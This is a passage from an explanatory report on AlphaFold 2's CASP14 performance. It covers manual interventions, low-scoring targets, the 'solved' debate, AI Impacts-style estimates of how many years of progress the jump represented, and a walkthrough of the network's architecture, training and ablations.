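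A later study, *Protein structure and folding pathway prediction based on remote homologs recognition*, instead concludes that AlphaFold 2's accuracy depends on template quality. It tested AlphaFold 2 on 551 proteins after removing every template with at least 30% sequence identity. When a good template remained, 88% of the models had a TM-score of at least 0.9. But proteins with good templates also tend to have many known relatives in the sequence databases, so the templates may not fully explain the accuracy. Knowledge of similar shapes probably helps AlphaFold 2, but its models of T1037 and the receptor are hard to explain as copies.

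### How much did people help?

Human teams may adjust their predictions by hand, and DeepMind did so in a few cases. Three of them mattered.

- T1044 is a virus enzyme of 2,180 residues, which the organisers also released as nine separate pieces. Predicting the pieces separately gave poor results for some of them, while the full chain partly collapsed, because DeepMind had trained the network on much shorter stretches. The team used the full sequence to find more relatives for each piece, predicted the pieces, and fed several of them back in as templates for the whole. One piece went from a GDT_TS of 16.6 to 83.3.
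- T1064, the SARS-CoV-2 protein, had only 19 sequences in its alignment. The team found five more and trained a special version of the network to produce varied guesses, then ranked the guesses mainly by the network's own confidence.
- T1024 is a transporter that switches between two shapes. All five original predictions showed the same one. The team grouped the templates by shape and used them to produce the other, which turned out to match the experiment.

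The changes to these three predictions raised DeepMind's average over all domains by 1.14 points, to 88.0. During the round, the team also retrained the network on longer stretches of protein, which fixed most of the collapse. When the team reran every target with the retrained network, the manual work added only 0.01 points. DeepMind's 18-point lead on the difficult targets therefore did not depend on the manual work.

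T1064 is often pictured to show how far ahead AlphaFold 2 was, with a gap of 44 points, but DeepMind names it as one of the targets that gained most from manual work. The five models DeepMind submitted for it averaged about 75, still far above the runner-up's 42.9.

### The five low scores

AlQuraishi worried that AlphaFold 2's high median score hid a group of very bad results, until he saw all the scores and found only five below 70. Two were for proteins whose structures came from NMR, and three were for proteins that were parts of larger assemblies.

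For T1029, one of the NMR proteins, the experimental structure seems to have been wrong. The best model from any group had a GDT_TS of only 47, according to *Assessment of Prediction Methods for Protein Structures*. When the NMR specialists went back to the raw data, AlphaFold 2's model fitted them better than the laboratory's structure did. They then used the model as a guide to work out a new structure, which matched the model with a GDT_TS of 89. That score is somewhat circular, but the better fit to the raw data does not have this problem. The other NMR protein, T1027, moves a great deal in solution, and AlphaFold 2 may have predicted one of its less common shapes.

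The shapes of the other three proteins depend partly on neighbouring chains. T1070 is part of a virus tail fibre, and one stretch of it forms its strands only when three copies wind together. The other two come from the base of a bacterial flagellum, where dozens of copies form rings and each extends a loop to the next. Predictors had to model one chain without knowing how the copies fit together. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say that this kind of mismatch is, in one sense, not a failure of computation. But the missing neighbours explain only part of the error. When Kinch and colleagues rescored the model of one flagellum protein against a version of the structure without the loop, its score rose only from 50.5 to 59.7. AlphaFold 2 had also put a long sheet at the wrong angle.

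### When the experiment is wrong

At CASP14, assessors could no longer safely assume that any large difference between a model and an experiment was an error in the model. Osnat Herzberg's laboratory noticed that one amino acid in AlphaFold 2's model of a virus tail protein had a different form from the one in the laboratory's own structure. The laboratory checked its data and found that it had made a mistake. AlphaFold 2 also appeared to have got a long loop in ORF8 wrong, until a second experimental structure showed the loop in a shape much closer to the prediction.

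The trend line for the best models falls from about 95 for the easiest proteins to about 85 for the hardest, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues could not tell how much of that fall came from errors like these in the measured structures. This uncertainty has little effect on the comparison between groups, because all their models were scored against the same flawed structures. If anything, the errors narrow the gap, because an error in the measured structure lowers the score of a nearly perfect model more than that of a model that was already wrong in the same place.

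### The argument over "solved"

The organisers qualified their published claim of a solution with the words "at least for single proteins". At the conference, Grishin (2020) put "solve" in quotation marks on a slide in *3D assessment*. John Moult, who has chaired every CASP, ended the opening talk, *Advancing solutions to the Protein Folding Problem*, with the line "Not an end, but a Beginning" and a list of problems that included protein complexes, protein motion and the binding of drug-like molecules.

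The disagreement is partly about how accurate a solution has to be. Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that CASP13 had already solved the problem "as classically defined, for most targets", because the best models usually had the right fold. Few people outside CASP noticed a solution in 2018. If the standard is a GDT_TS above 90, AlphaFold 2 met it for 63% of its domains. For some of the rest, the laboratory structure was not good enough to tell whether the prediction was that accurate.

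Another objection is that AlphaFold 2 works from a table of related sequences, which a real protein doesn't need in order to fold. It also tends to give one shape for a protein that has several, as with the transporter. Most proteins work in complexes, and overall progress on those at CASP14 was small. Lupas and colleagues accept most of these limits. They answer yes for most proteins that have a settled fold, provided the program can search the sequence and structure databases, and no for how proteins fold, move and find their partners.

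AlQuraishi defends the word "solved" in a narrower sense. He thinks AlphaFold 2 can predict the structure of an ordinary single chain to within 3 or 4 Å more than 90% of the time, given related sequences. He argues that this turned most of the remaining problems, including complexes, from scientific problems into engineering ones, because specialists now knew roughly what they had to build, even if building it took more work than everything before. He excluded the folding process, which he thought might take five more years or a hundred to solve. He also noticed that the people most ready to call the problem solved were those whose own research AlphaFold 2 had made obsolete, and that opinion was more divided further from the field.

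## How many years of earlier progress was the jump worth?

The jump was worth between about one year and more than a century of earlier progress, depending on which part of CASP's history counts as the earlier trend. An estimate of four to six years is the easiest to defend. These figures use a method from AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop. AI Impacts does not seem to have applied it to protein structure prediction, so the calculations below are original to this report.

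### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the steps. A researcher collects the best result at each date, picks the stretch of the record that best represents the trend so far, and divides the gain over that stretch by its length. This gives a yearly rate, r. The size of the jump is then

discontinuity in years = (new result − last result) / r − years between them

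AI Impacts gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units and had been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but five years had passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Extrapolating the trend gives the same answer, because the measure would have reached 610 and the excess of 190 units is worth 95 years.

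AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is worth more than ten years of earlier progress and large if it is worth at least a hundred. A researcher also judges whether it is robust, meaning that it clearly departs from an established trend. If the earlier data points are few or irregular, a new one can lie far above any line through them without being very surprising.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) covers 21 areas, from bridge spans to nuclear weapons. It does not cover protein folding, and its last substantial update came in April 2020, seven months before CASP14. Two of the areas concern AI. One is chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the other is image recognition, where a neural network called AlexNet won the main contest, ImageNet, in 2012. Neither area had a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress.

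### Three baselines, three answers

The best-known record of progress at CASP is a bar chart in DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the company's announcement of its CASP14 result. For each round since 2006, it shows the best team's median GDT_TS on free-modelling targets, using the best of the team's five models for each protein. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) reprinted the series, again as a chart without yearly values. Our World in Data (2022) provides a table, but had to read its eight values off the chart with a digitising tool.

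The last three scores matter most. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) puts them at around 40 in 2016, a little under 60 in 2018 and 87.0 in 2020. If the 2018 score was 59, AlphaFold 2 improved on it by 28 points in two years. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, no model had scored significantly above 40 before 2018.

The first baseline is the flat record from 2006 to 2016. If the best score in 2006 was 35, the rise to 40 averaged half a point a year, and the jump was worth 28 / 0.5 − 2 = 54 years. If the 2006 score was 38, the rate falls to 0.2 points a year and the answer rises to 138 years. If it was 40, the rate is zero and the calculation has no answer. Each score is a median over a few dozen proteins at most, so a difference of three points could easily come from the choice of targets. This baseline shows that the jump was very large compared with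 the flat years, but it can't give a reliable number.

A second baseline uses the faster years from 2012 to 2016. AlQuraishi's estimate that AlphaFold 1 was worth 1.8 normal rounds implies a normal gain of about 10 points per round, or 5 a year. At that rate, AlphaFold 2's 28-point gain would have taken 5.6 years. It took the two years between rounds, so the jump was worth 3.6 years of extra progress. This calculation mixes AlQuraishi's average scores with DeepMind's medians.

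The third baseline includes AlphaFold 1. From 2016 to 2018, the best median rose by 19 points, or 9.5 a year, which makes AlphaFold 2's jump worth 28 / 9.5 − 2 = 0.9 years. Over a longer period, from an assumed 35 in 2006 to AlphaFold 1's 59 in 2018, the best median rose by an average of 2 points a year, which makes the jump worth 28 / 2 − 2 = 12 years.

| Earlier trend | Points per year | Discontinuity |
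|---|---|---|
| Flat record, 2006–2016 | 0 to 0.5 | 54 years or more |
| Faster years, 2012–2016 | 5 | 3.6 years |
| AlphaFold 1 only, 2016–2018 | 9.5 | 0.9 years |
| Whole record, 2006–2018 | about 2 | about 12 years |

### Which trend would AI Impacts have used?

AI Impacts has a rule for records that speed up, but it does not settle this question. The researcher keeps the same expected rate after one surprising jump and starts a new, faster trend after two in a row.

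DeepMind's series contains only one fast interval before AlphaFold 2, from 2016 to 2018. The rule therefore favours using the whole record, which gives an answer of about 12 years, just enough for a substantial discontinuity. That answer assumes a starting score of 35 for 2006. A starting score of 30 would give 9.6 years, which is below the threshold.

AlQuraishi's series leads to the opposite conclusion. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, scores rose by roughly 18 points from 2014 to 2016 and again from 2016 to 2018. Because both intervals were fast, the expected rate for 2020 is 9 points a year. AlphaFold 2 averaged about 85 on the difficult targets, 27 points above AlphaFold 1's 58. That gain is three years of progress at the expected rate, and it came in two years, so the jump was worth one extra year.

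AI Impacts' past cases include precedents for both. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, made a 26-year jump in 1986. AI Impacts did not treat this as the start of a faster trend, and counted the next big rise, in 1987, as a 140-year jump. For AlexNet, however, it compared the result with only the previous two years of competition data, which was all the contest had. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that its researchers use judgement to extrapolate past progress.

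The flat record is the hardest baseline to defend for an event in 2020, because the field already knew that the flat years were over and the organisers had written at length about why. A figure of 54 years or more describes how astonishing AlphaFold 2 would have been to someone who had stopped following CASP in 2014. The departure from the later trend is unlikely to be robust either, since a trend based on two or three points is consistent with almost any result.

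### The field without DeepMind

Another approach is to leave DeepMind out of the baseline. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind’s protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) reports that DeepMind's lead over the next team on the hardest proteins was about 6 points in 2018 and 25 in 2020. Subtracting these leads from DeepMind's medians puts the second-best team at about 53 in 2018 and 62 in 2020. From 40 in 2016, the gain is 22 points in four years, or 5.5 a year.

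At this pace, the other teams would have needed 4.5 years to make up 25 points. Between 2018 and 2020 they gained more slowly, at 4.5 points a year, and at that rate they would have needed 5.6 years. Both estimates hold only if they neither sped up nor learned anything from AlphaFold 2.

These estimates may also understate what DeepMind added, because part of its rivals' progress came from DeepMind. MIT Technology Review notes that many groups, including the runner-up, adapted their systems after 2018 to work more like AlphaFold 1. Without DeepMind's first entry, the field would probably have moved more slowly, and the gap would have equaled more years of progress.

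### A score that cannot go much above 90

The maximum GDT_TS is 100, but the practical limit is lower. The day after the announcement, the crystallographer Randy Read pointed out on a mailing list (*alpha-Fold 2?*, 2020) that models copied from a protein's closest relatives score around 90 to 95, and that careful experiments on the same protein disagree by 0.4 to 0.8 Å. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also note that the trend lines of earlier rounds levelled off at about 90 for the easiest targets.

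If 95 is the highest achievable score, AlphaFold 1 left only 36 points to gain, and AlphaFold 2 gained 28 of them. A system that gained all 36 would have been 5.2 years ahead of the 2012–2016 trend and 1.8 years ahead of the 2016–2018 trend, so no system could have reached AI Impacts' ten-year threshold in 2020 on either baseline. AlphaFold 2's shortfall therefore reflects the limit of the scale as much as its own performance.

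The size of the jump also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. When it's unclear whether a trend is linear or exponential, AI Impacts tends to assume it's exponential. The best median grew by a factor of 59 / 40 = 1.475 from 2016 to 2018, and the same growth over the next two years gives 59 × 1.475 = 87.0, which is AlphaFold 2's score, so there would be no discontinuity. But an exponential is the wrong curve for this score, because it predicts 128 for 2022 and the maximum is 100.

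It makes more sense to measure how much error remains. AI Impacts did this for AlexNet, testing the logarithm of the error rate as well as the rate itself. On a logarithmic scale, every halving of the error counts as the same amount of progress. With a limit of 95, the best team's shortfall was 55 points in 2016, 36 in 2018 and 8 in 2020. AlphaFold 1 removed about a third of the error and AlphaFold 2 removed more than three quarters of what was left:

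ln(36 / 8) / [ln(55 / 36) / 2] − 2 ≈ 5.1 years

With a score limit of 100, the jump was worth 4.0 years of earlier progress. Although the baseline includes AlphaFold 1, this is much more than the 0.9 years calculated from the raw scores, because the last points before the limit are harder to gain.

The estimates that allow for both rivals and the faster progress of the 2010s therefore fall between 3.6 and 5.6 years. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since they all rely on the same few scores. It still suggests that AlphaFold 2 arrived two or three CASP rounds early and that the jump was well short of what AI Impacts calls a substantial discontinuity.

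According to an essay on the forecasting site Metaculus, this limit means that an improvement as large as AlphaFold 2's cannot happen again unless CASP changes its objective or how it measures performance. Future progress on single proteins would look slow on this chart no matter how good the systems became.

### Other measures, other answers

The jump would probably look larger on GDT_HA, a stricter score whose cutoffs are half as wide as those of GDT_TS. The effect can be seen by repeatedly halving the error in an artificial model in which every residue is off by the same distance.

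| Error of every residue | GDT_TS | GDT_HA |
|---|---|---|
| 12 Å | 0 | 0 |
| 6 Å | 25 | 0 |
| 3 Å | 50 | 25 |
| 1.5 Å | 75 | 50 |
| 0.75 Å | 100 | 75 |
| 0.375 Å | 100 | 100 |

Reducing the error from 12 to 6 Å, as happens when a method gets the overall fold right, adds 25 points to GDT_TS and nothing to GDT_HA. Improvements below 1 Å can raise GDT_HA but not GDT_TS. Much of the progress before 2020 was in finding the right fold, while AlphaFold 2's advantage was in the details of the structure. The earlier rate of progress should therefore be lower on GDT_HA, and the last jump larger. AlQuraishi's plot of GDT_HA up to 2018 fits this.

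RMSD has no cutoffs, but equal progress can be defined in more than one way. An improvement from 12 to 6 Å is four times as large in ångströms as one from 3 to 1.5 Å, but both halve the error.

The estimate also depends on whose models are scored. CASP averages the best model from any group for each free-modelling target. This average was 52.9 in 2016, about 13 points above the best single team's median in DeepMind's chart, and 65.7 in 2018, a gain of 6.4 points a year. CASP's trend line for 2020 ends at about 85 for difficult targets. At the earlier rate, that 19.3-point rise would have taken about three years instead of two, so AlphaFold 2's jump was worth about one year of earlier progress.

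Pearce and Zhang give TM-scores back to 2006, so this estimate needs no assumed starting point. Free-modelling scores rose from 0.38 in 2006 to 0.47 in 2014 and 0.65 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.84 in 2020. Not counting the two years since 2018, the jump of 0.19 was worth 15 years of progress at the 2006–2014 rate, 6.4 years at the 2006–2018 rate, and 2.2 years at the 2014–2018 rate. Scores on this measure evidently rose slightly even in the slow years, so those years give a usable answer here, unlike in DeepMind's series.

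Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* goes back further, to the first round in 1994. It gives the best overall median, for easy and hard targets together, as 47 in 1994 and around 60 in 2002. Scores then stagnated until AlphaFold 1 raised the winning score by more than 10 percent. If that brought it to about 66 in 2018, the average gain was 0.8 points a year, and the step to 92.4 was worth about 31 years. This is only a rough check, because the mix of targets changed a great deal. Still, the average rate from the start of each record to 2018 makes the same jump worth 6, 12 or 31 years.

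The CASP14 targets also seem to have been harder than those in the rounds just before it, which would make all these figures slightly too low.

### What did people expect?

Forecasts avoid the problem of choosing a baseline, because forecasters have already weighed the past record. AlQuraishi was one of the few people who wrote one down. In December 2018, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* projected an average score near 85 by 2022 if AlphaFold 1's pace continued. AlphaFold 2 averaged 84.6 on the difficult targets in 2020, two years ahead of that projection.

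But AlQuraishi doubted that the pace would last. Unlike data in other areas of machine learning, the supply of new protein structures for training was not growing at an increasing rate, so waiting for more data would not help. DeepMind's entry into the field was also a one-time event, and the benefit of its excellent engineering might not recur.

After CASP14, AlQuraishi described a much bigger surprise. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he recalls that in 2018 he did not expect scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s, though he admits he never wrote this down. He had also expected a median RMSD of 4 Å by 2022, but AlphaFold 2 reached 1.6 Å in 2020. He had not thought that possible before the end of the 2020s, and perhaps not without simulating the physics. By these expectations, AlphaFold 2 arrived most of a decade early. He compares it to having 2020's ImageNet accuracy in 2012.

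A remembered expectation is weaker evidence than a dated forecast, especially after a shock. But there is some reason to trust AlQuraishi's memory. When people on Twitter quoted his 2018 post as proof that he had predicted the result, he corrected them, even though this made him look like a worse forecaster. His written forecast was about getting the overall shape right, and the remembered one was about getting nearly all the details right. AlphaFold 2 achieved both at once, beating the second forecast by much more than the first.

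Others reported surprise without giving dates. The structural biologist Venki Ramakrishnan, then president of the Royal Society, said in DeepMind's announcement that the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". He named no one who had made such a prediction, and a company's press release is not a neutral source. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, also say the scientific community did not expect the improvement, and cite conference attendees who were "in shock".

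Forecasters on Metaculus may have been less surprised. From early 2019, they put the chance of a breakthrough in accurately predicting protein structure before 2031 above 80%, but the question's definition of a breakthrough was so strict that AlphaFold 2 did not technically qualify. Some time after CASP15 ended in December 2022, Metaculus' *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021) still listed the breakthrough question at 99%.

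The forecast also gives very little information about timing. If each year from 2019 to 2030 had the same chance of a breakthrough, given that none had happened yet, an 80% chance over the twelve years would imply a chance of 1 − 0.2^(2/12), or about 24%, by the end of 2020. But a forecaster who was sure nothing would happen before 2025 could also have given 80%, as could one who expected a breakthrough at the next CASP.

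## How does AlphaFold 2 work, and which parts made the difference?

AlphaFold 2 is a single neural network that predicts atomic coordinates directly from a protein's sequence and the sequences of related proteins. AlphaFold 1 predicted distances between residues, then used a separate search to find a shape that fitted them. No single part of the new system accounts for the gain in accuracy. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the system and reports the effects of removing parts of it.

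The SARS-CoV-2 protein ORF8, target T1064 at CASP14, is a useful example to follow through the system. It has only 106 residues, but few related proteins are known, and the network needed nearly all of its layers to reach a good structure.

### From a sequence to two tables

The program starts by searching four databases for related sequences. One of them, the Big Fantastic Database (BFD), holds about 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families. Many of the sequences come from DNA collected in soil and seawater. DeepMind's team built BFD for this work but released it publicly, and several other CASP groups used it. The search found 19 sequences for ORF8 and 5,702 for LmrP, the transporter that switches between two shapes. The program also searches the PDB for up to four templates.

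The network stores its information about the protein in two tables. One is the MSA representation, which has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue, or about 19 × 106 cells for ORF8. Each cell holds a list of numbers that at first mainly encodes the amino acid at that position, and the network then rewrites the list many times. If an alignment has thousands of sequences, the program groups similar ones, puts randomly chosen representatives in this table, and runs a larger sample of the rest through a smaller network that needs less computation.

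The other table is the pair representation, which has a cell for every pair of residues, or 106 × 106 = 11,236 cells for ORF8. The review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* describes it as a generalised contact map, with a list of numbers for each pair instead of a yes or no. According to Hayduk (2026) in *The Annotated AlphaFold2*, a walkthrough with working code, the table starts with only the identities of the two amino acids and their separation along the chain, with separations above 32 counted as 32. Any templates add their known geometry, but the table contains no coevolutionary information at the start.

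Earlier methods, including AlphaFold 1, reduced the alignment to statistics for each pair of positions and gave those to the network. AlphaFold 2 gives the network the alignment itself, so the network can learn during training how to extract evidence from it, including patterns across more than two positions that pairwise statistics would miss.

### What attention does

The network updates both tables mainly through attention, a method that came from machine translation. Attention lets each item draw information from the others, in proportions that the network calculates for each input. Here the items are usually residues instead of words.

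*Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains the mechanism in terms of three lists of numbers that the network calculates for each residue. The query encodes what kind of partner is relevant to the residue, the key encodes what kind of residue it is, and the value holds the information it can pass on. To update residue i, the program compares its query with the key of every residue j by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. This gives a score sᵢⱼ, which becomes a weight:

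wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The weights add up to 1, and residue i receives a mixture of all the values in those proportions. If three residues have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network learns how to calculate queries, keys and values during training, so the descriptions above are only their intended use.

AlphaFold 1's network, like most image-recognition networks of its time, passed information between nearby cells of a grid, so a signal needed many layers to cross a large protein. AlphaFold 2 uses attention, which lets any two residues exchange information in one step.

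### The Evoformer

The main part of the network, the Evoformer, consists of 48 blocks, each with its own learned weights. Each block updates the MSA representation, then the pair representation, and passes both to the next block.

In the MSA representation, attention runs along the rows, between the residues of one sequence, and then down the columns, between different sequences at the same position. In the row step, the pair representation adds a number to each score. For the three residues with scores of 2, 1 and 0, strong evidence in the pair representation that the last one is close by might add 3 to its score. The weights would then change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so most of the information would come from the residue that is probably close in space.

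Information also flows the other way. For each pair of positions, the program multiplies their entries in every row and averages the products over the rows. In the earlier example of coevolution, positions 12 and 47 have opposite charges. If +1 stands for a positive charge and −1 for a negative one, every product is −1, and so is the average. For two unrelated positions with an even mix of charges, the products tend to cancel and the average is near 0. The real entries are learned lists of numbers, but the principle is the same.

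Earlier networks transferred information from the alignment to the pairs only once. The Evoformer does this in all 48 blocks, so a rough estimate of the structure can change how the network processes the alignment, and the result can then improve the estimate.

### Why triangles?

The distances in a real structure must be consistent with one another. If residues A and B are 5 Å apart and B and C are 6 Å apart, then A and C must be between 1 and 11 Å apart. If the alignment gives little information about A and C, a network that treats each pair separately might predict that they are 20 Å apart, but no three points in space can have those distances. AlphaFold 1 could produce such a set of distances, and its search could then only find a structure that fit them approximately.

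AlphaFold 2 updates the pair A–C using the pairs A–B and B–C, and the equivalent two pairs for every other residue. Suppose another residue, D, is 12 Å from A and 4 Å from C. The distance A–C must then be between 8 and 16 Å. Combined with the limits from B, this narrows the range to between 8 and 11 Å. Each pair in ORF8 belongs to 104 such triangles.

The Evoformer does this in two ways. One is attention between pairs that share a residue, in which the remaining side of the triangle adds to the score. The other is a multiplication, which without its scaling steps looks like this:

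change in zᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖ × bⱼₖ

Here zᵢⱼ is the entry for the pair i–j, and the program calculates a and b from the entries for i–k and j–k. If a and b were 1 for pairs in contact and 0 for all others, the sum would count the residues that are in contact with both i and j. If that count is at least 1, i and j can be no more than 16 Å apart, because each is within 8 Å of the same residue.

This design doesn't force the distances to be consistent. DeepMind made it easy for information to pass between the three sides of a triangle, and left the network to learn the triangle rule from real structures. AlQuraishi, who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, writes in his blog post *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021) that many groups, including his own, had been trying to impose the rule mathematically.

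### The structure module

The next part, the structure module, turns the tables into a shape. It uses the pair representation and the row of the MSA representation that belongs to the target protein. It treats each residue as a small rigid triangle of three backbone atoms, with a position and an orientation. Together these form a frame, T = (R, t), where R is a rotation and t a shift. If a point has the position x in the residue's own coordinates, then its position in the coordinates of the whole protein is

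T∘x = Rx + t

According to *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine*, all the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way. Eight rounds of updates, all using the same weights, then move and turn them into place.

The triangles are not joined while this happens. In a connected chain, turning one residue swings everything after it, so correcting one loop can disrupt another part of the model. With separate triangles, the network can adjust every part of the protein at once. Jumper and colleagues call this a "residue gas". The chain often has small breaks at this stage. A penalty late in training discourages them, and a standard physics program repairs any that remain after prediction. This repair makes the bonds realistic but does not improve the accuracy scores. Small networks predict the angles of the side chains.

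The structure module uses a special form of attention called invariant point attention. As well as a normal query and key, each residue generates several points in space, in its own coordinates. The program converts them all to the coordinates of the whole protein and lowers the score for two residues if their points are far apart:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ + bᵢⱼ − γ Σₚ |Tᵢ∘qᵢᵖ − Tⱼ∘kⱼᵖ|²

The term qᵢ·kⱼ is the ordinary match between query and key, bᵢⱼ comes from the pair representation, and the last term adds up the squared distances between the points qᵢᵖ and kⱼᵖ. The learned number γ sets how much distance matters. The formula omits some fixed scaling factors. If γ is 0.1, and one residue's point is 1 Å from the query point while another's is 6 Å away, the penalties are 0.1 and 3.6. All else being equal, the nearer residue gets about 33 times (e^3.5) as much weight.

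A query point can lie in any direction from its residue, so a partner can score highly for being in a particular place, such as 5 Å in front of the residue. Rotating or moving the whole protein doesn't change the distances between points, so the scores stay the same, which is why the name includes "invariant". Without this property, the network would have to learn that a rotated protein is still the same protein.

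### Recycling and confidence

After the structure module finishes, the program feeds the results back into the start of the network and runs the network again, normally three more times. DeepMind calls this recycling. The extra passes add little to training time, because the program calculates corrections to the weights only from the last pass.

To see how a structure develops, Jumper and colleagues froze the main network and trained a separate structure module for each of its 48 blocks. The network ran through the blocks four times, which gave 192 intermediate structures per protein. For LmrP, which has thousands of related sequences, the final structure appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, the network rearranged helices and strands repeatedly and settled on a structure only near the end. AlQuraishi says the animation of ORF8 almost resembles a simulation of physical folding,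 though it isn't one.

The network also estimates its own accuracy for every residue. The measure it estimates, called lDDT, compares the distances from a residue to its neighbours in the model with the same distances in the experimental structure. Unlike GDT_TS, it does not require laying one structure over the other, so a badly angled domain does not lower the scores of residues elsewhere. AlphaFold 2's estimate, pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100. On 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data, the best straight-line fit was

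actual lDDT = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

A chain with a pLDDT of 90 therefore had an actual score of about 89 on average. The correlation was 0.76, so an individual chain's score could differ noticeably from the average for its pLDDT.

At CASP14, DeepMind made five predictions for each protein, each with a different set of weights, and used pLDDT, the model's estimate of its own accuracy, to choose which to rank first. Jumper and colleagues report that the top-ranked predictions scored only 0.7 points higher in GDT_TS than the average of all five. The pLDDT values for individual residues are more useful to biologists, because they show which parts of a prediction are reliable. Low values can also mark stretches of the protein that have no fixed structure.

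### How DeepMind trained the network

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 mainly on PDB structures released by the end of April 2018. The program drew proteins at random, with a correction to keep large families of near-identical structures from dominating, and cut each one to a stretch of 256 residues. It then predicted the structure, measured the error, and adjusted its weights slightly to reduce that error. It repeated this for about 10 million samples.

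DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 end to end, using the error in the final coordinates to adjust every weight in the network, including those that process the alignment. In AlphaFold 1, errors from the separate folding step could not be used to improve the network.

The main measure of error is the frame-aligned point error, or FAPE. It compares the position of every atom, as measured from every residue, with the same quantity in the experimental structure:

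FAPE = (1/Z) × averageₖ,ᵢ of min( |Tₖ⁻¹∘xᵢ − T̂ₖ⁻¹∘x̂ᵢ| , d )

Here xᵢ is the predicted position of atom i and Tₖ the predicted frame of residue k. The hats mark the true values, and T⁻¹ converts a position into the residue's own coordinates. Z is a constant that sets the scale, and d is an upper limit, usually 10 Å. Because of the limit, small errors still count even when a domain elsewhere is in completely the wrong place. GDT_TS has the same advantage over RMSD.

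FAPE also detects orientation errors. Suppose an atom should lie 5 Å straight ahead of residue k, and a model puts both in the right place but turns the residue by 90°. The distance between them is still correct, but the atom's position in the residue's own coordinates changes from (5, 0, 0) to (0, −5, 0), an error of about 7.1 Å. FAPE penalises mirror images too, because they put atoms on the wrong side of a residue. Side chains can only meet correctly if the residues face the right way, so this emphasis on orientation probably contributed to AlphaFold 2's large lead in placing side chains.

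The team also trained the network on several other tasks. In one, borrowed from language models, the program hides or changes some of the amino acids in the alignment, and the network has to recover the originals. If position 12 is hidden and position 47 is negatively charged, a network that has learned the link between them can infer that position 12 is probably positive. The task therefore trains the network to find coevolution without anyone specifying a formula for it. The network learned this task and structure prediction at the same time.

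Finally, the team used the network's own predictions as extra training data, a method called self-distillation. They trained a first version, predicted structures for 355,993 sequences with no known structure, and kept the confident predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, taking 75% of its examples from these predictions and 25% from the PDB. The new network could still learn from the old one's predictions because it had to reach the same structure from less evidence. It got only part of each protein's alignment and a piece of the chain, while the old network had the full alignment.

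AlphaFold 2 often leaves the right space for metal ions and other small molecules, even though it does not model them. Many structures in the PDB contain these molecules, and the network learned to predict proteins as they would appear there. On the CASP14 target T1056, it placed the side chains around a zinc ion correctly without predicting the ion.

### Which parts made the difference?

In an ablation test, researchers remove a component, retrain the network, and measure the loss of accuracy. Jumper and colleagues ran a series of these tests on 87 CASP14 domains and on 2,261 other protein chains for which templates were of little help. They plotted the results as differences from an average of three normal training runs, and concluded that many different mechanisms contribute. They gave exact figures for a related test, in which they kept the network unchanged but removed sequence databases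 from the search. The table combines these results with other reported effects.

| Part removed | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| BFD database | 0.4 points of GDT lower |
| MGnify database (DNA from the environment) | 0.7 points lower |
| BFD and MGnify together | 6.1 points lower |
| Invariant point attention | Almost none |
| Invariant point attention and recycling together | Large loss |
| One of the two kinds of triangle update | Still accurate, but less so |
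| Self-distillation | Considerable loss |
| Masked-sequence task | Large loss for proteins with few relatives |
| Templates | Small, except for proteins with few relatives |
| Final physics-based repair | None |

AlphaFold 2 performs almost as well without invariant point attention, which shocked AlQuraishi. Invariant point attention had been the most talked-about part of the system before the paper came out, and many researchers had been working on similar methods. Without it, the network reads the coordinates directly from the target's row of the MSA representation, with no spatial reasoning. AlQuraishi concludes that this row is the centre of the design and that the pair representation mostly serves as a kind of memory for it.

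AlQuraishi reads the plot as showing that the network also does nearly as well without recycling, as long as it keeps invariant point attention, but a reader objected in the comments that the score drops a lot without it. The paper supports the reader, saying that recycling "contributes markedly to accuracy". Everyone agrees that removing both recycling and invariant point attention greatly reduces accuracy.

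This means that the two parts can partly replace each other, because both refine a rough structure. The databases show the same effect. If BFD and MGnify contributed separately, removing both should lower accuracy by 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 points, but it lowers it by 6.1. Tests that remove one part at a time therefore make each part look less important than it is. They can still rule out the idea that AlphaFold 2 succeeded because of one trick. It led by 18 points on the difficult CASP14 targets, and even losing both databases would have removed only about a third of that lead.

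The alignment is harder to replace than any part of the network. Accuracy falls substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and more than about 100 bring only small gains. DeepMind's work on LmrP during CASP14 showed how strongly a deep alignment can outweigh other evidence. To predict the protein's other shape, the team supplied only templates that had it, but these had little effect on the prediction. The prediction followed the templates once the team deleted the alignment, and still did when they restored the top 30 of the 5,702 sequences.

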